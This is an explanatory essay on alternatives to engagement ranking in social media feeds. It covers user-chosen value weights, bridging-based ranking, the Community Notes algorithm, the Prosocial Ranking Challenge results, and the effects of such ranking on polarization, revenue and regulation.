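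People who see more of the values they already hold may come to hold them more rigidly. A related problem appeared in Milli and colleagues' study, where ranking by stated preference showed participants fewer posts from the other political side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can push a value beyond its normal range in the population, or mixing in posts that express other values but are widely appreciated. The risk of entrenchment is probably greater for teenagers than for adults, whose priorities change little in a decade. It has to be weighed against the present arrangement, in which a company's formula may push everyone towards the same values without asking them. If users chose their own weights, no single criterion would apply to the whole population, and a wider range of cultural variants might survive.

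### Who writes the list of values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that one theory of values isn't enough. They gathered 145 values from six lists, some from psychology and some about social media, and discarded or merged them until 78 remained. Their browser extension rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values a user has picked and reorders the X feed within about ten seconds. Of the 12 people they interviewed, 10 preferred the full library to a single list after trying both.

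They also ran an experiment with 257 people, who had either the full library or one of the six lists. Both groups tended to ask for more cheerful, useful or wise posts and less spam. But people with a single list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers think people with the full library may have used more specific values instead, such as tolerance and compassion. Whatever the reason, the choice of list changed what people asked for. A company that looked only at the equality slider could easily conclude that people with the full library didn't care about equality.

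Some values can't go on such a list. Kolluri and colleagues left out diversity of content because a single post can't be diverse. Any system that scores posts one at a time has this limit, and could fill a feed with fifteen excellent articles about the same event.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) say that companies usually bring values into ranking when staff notice a problem such as clickbait, train software to recognize it, and adjust the ranking. This favours the problems that designers and their friends happen to notice, and gives the designers' moral views more weight than anyone else's. The paper contrasts this with a food charity whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build models of their own priorities. Each model's output then counted as a vote on where deliveries should go. The system distributed food better, and the people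 involved thought it was fairer.

Such a vote would be much harder to run among billions of people who disagree about religion and politics. Individual sliders avoid the need for a vote, but somebody still has to write the definitions and choose the default settings, which matter most for users who never touch a slider.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

Another approach changes whose posts get exposure. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Their study followed 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, each person got one of three feeds: an engagement-ranked feed built to resemble those of X and Meta, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the reach of the most extreme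 and prolific users.

Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 percent for political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Users of the chronological feed also had a positive experience, so part of the improvement may come from dropping engagement ranking rather than from the new criterion.

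The two accounts differ on how the diversified feed worked. Kellogg Insight says it did not evaluate content and only showed fewer posts from certain accounts. Northwestern says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the fall in toxicity is partly what the software was designed to produce. The result is more interesting if Kellogg Insight is right, because a platform could then reduce toxicity without deciding which posts are acceptable.

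People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They also misjudged how others felt about toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was, which the researchers hadn't expected, although a quotation in Northwestern's account contradicts this. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often come with visible arguments, which make people seem to disapprove. If so, this counts against Brinkmann and colleagues' earlier suggestion that feeds lead people to overestimate approval of outrage.

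The engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the experiment reacted to toxic posts, and Brady thinks small groups produce most of the extreme content and most of the engagement with it. An engagement score may therefore reflect the habits of a very active minority more than what most users want.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say the aim is to increase understanding and trust across divides, and to make conflict more productive rather than eliminate it. The simplest method, max-min agreement, scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this method in connection with a project for Israeli and Palestinian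 peacebuilders.

Suppose 70 percent of a platform's users belong to group A and 30 percent to group B. The approval rates below are invented.

| Post | Group A | Group B | All users | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to group B's leader | 90% | 5% | 64.5% | 5% |
| Accurate report that embarrasses group B | 80% | 20% | 62.0% | 20% |
| Common myth about curing colds | 62% | 60% | 61.4% | 60% |
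| Plan to repair a bridge both groups use | 60% | 55% | 58.5% | 55% |
| Photograph of a sunset | 58% | 58% | 58.0% | 58% |

Ranking by overall approval puts the insult first, because group A is large and loves it. Ranking by max-min agreement puts the insult last and moves the repair plan up to third. But it also ranks the sunset above the accurate report, and it puts the myth first because both groups believe it.

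A platform can reduce the blandness by comparing political posts only with other political posts, so that posts about sunsets don't compete with news. Mistakes that both groups share are harder to correct, since neither group has a reason to object, and the platform would need another source of information, such as fact-checkers. The result also depends on how the platform divides people. If the groups are two political parties, a post that unites both against immigrants will score well.

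X uses a more elaborate version in Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022) explains that the algorithm doesn't sort people into groups. It learns a position for each rater and each note on a continuous scale, based on who tends to agree with whom. Leaving out terms for the average rating and for how generous each rater is, the prediction is:

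predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Suppose nine in ten raters are at +1 and the rest at −1. A partisan note with a general helpfulness of 0.1 and a position of 0.8 gets 0.9 from the majority and −0.7 from the minority, an average of 0.74. A neutral note with a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0 gets 0.5 from everybody. The algorithm still scores the neutral note higher, because it uses general helpfulness instead of the average rating. This makes it harder for a majority to win just by outvoting everyone else. Community Notes only selects notes, though, so its use on X provides little evidence of how well bridging would work as the main criterion for a feed.

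### Five rankers over six months

The first experiment to compare several alternative ranking algorithms on several platforms began as a competition among researchers. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either left their feeds unchanged or changed them with one of five rankers.

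| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
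| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. For comparison, the ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shifted warmth towards the other party by about 2 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. The effect is only just statistically significant, and the team had planned to test ten main outcomes, so one could easily have come out significant by chance. The estimates for all five rankers show a decrease, which is reassuring, but they share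 a comparison group, so they are not independent.

Trust in other people also rose slightly, but there was no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The team left its analysis of how toxic people's feeds were to a later paper.

People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, with an index covering meaningful connections, useful learning and unpleasant content falling by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is often depressing or because these rankers removed posts that people valued. Bluesky users had enjoyed their diversified feed more, so the effect on enjoyment seems to depend on which posts the new criterion adds and which it removes.

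Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to max-min agreement. GPT-4o-mini predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and the post's score was the lower of the two predictions. Nobody had systematically checked those predictions against real Democrats and Republicans, so the weak result is only limited evidence against ranking by the actual approval of both sides.

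The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians might change what they write. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the ranker rewards, and a chatbot can make almost any post sound compassionate and curious.

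### Revenue and legal rights

Companies may not want a better criterion if it costs them money. In the Challenge, the rankers reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. Diverse Approval was an exception, and significantly reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues don't know why X differed. They conclude that not every platform has reached the point where doing more good requires giving up profit. This is encouraging, but the extension measured time only on computers, and time spent isn't the same as revenue.

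The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes another experiment, by Jason Burton and colleagues, in which different ranking helped people form more accurate and less polarized beliefs. It also suggests that political regulation may be needed if platforms see such algorithms as a threat to their business. Some of the Challenge team are building an open-source recommender that Bluesky users can choose, without waiting for the big companies.

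The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. That version could be a chronological feed, but a list of the most-liked videos in the country would also seem to qualify, so a platform can still select by engagement.

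Such options may attract few users. Before the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24 percent of the American participants used the chronological feed, which X makes easy to find. The share could be much lower on an app that hides the choice in a settings menu. A right to switch can help the people who use it, but it will hardly change what creators make while most of their audience keeps the default.

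### Whether a new criterion tracks goodness

Most of these criteria don't track goodness, because facts about what is good don't affect what they select. A fraudulent appeal for a sick child can express caring as strongly as a real one, so it would rank just as high for a user who asked for caring. Requiring approval from both sides does better when one side notices a mistake the other missed. The Challenge team ran into a cruder problem when a classifier meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, so they removed it.

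Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe Facebook's 2018 goal of "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit proxy for well-being, but publishers and political parties turned to outrage to score well on it.

Replacing engagement with another imperfect proxy can still be worthwhile. For political tweets, the 2023 audit of Twitter implied a correlation of roughly −0.07 between the ranking score and what people wanted to see. If tweets were ranked by a criterion with a correlation of just +0.1, the top 1 percent would be about 0.27 standard deviations better than average, instead of 0.18 worse under the current score.

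Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish between signals and metrics. Signals are used to rank individual posts, so they have to be fast and will probably be crude. Metrics are used to evaluate the whole system, and can draw on slower evidence from the people it affects. This distinction suggests that a platform could do more than find a slightly better proxy. It could try many ranking formulas and keep the ones that do best on the slower evidence. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues propose showing people a summary of their past month's use, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. If a platform chose its formula by the answers, what people endorse on reflection would affect what spreads.

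This would need large experiments. A simple comparison needs about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the Challenge's 0.027 standard deviations. That is a lot for academics but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The company would still have to guard against formulas that raise approval by changing what people approve of, and decide what to do when a formula improves one metric but worsens another. In the Challenge, Add News reduced polarization but worsened people's experience of the platforms, and no experiment can determine how much worse an experience is acceptable for a given reduction in polarization.
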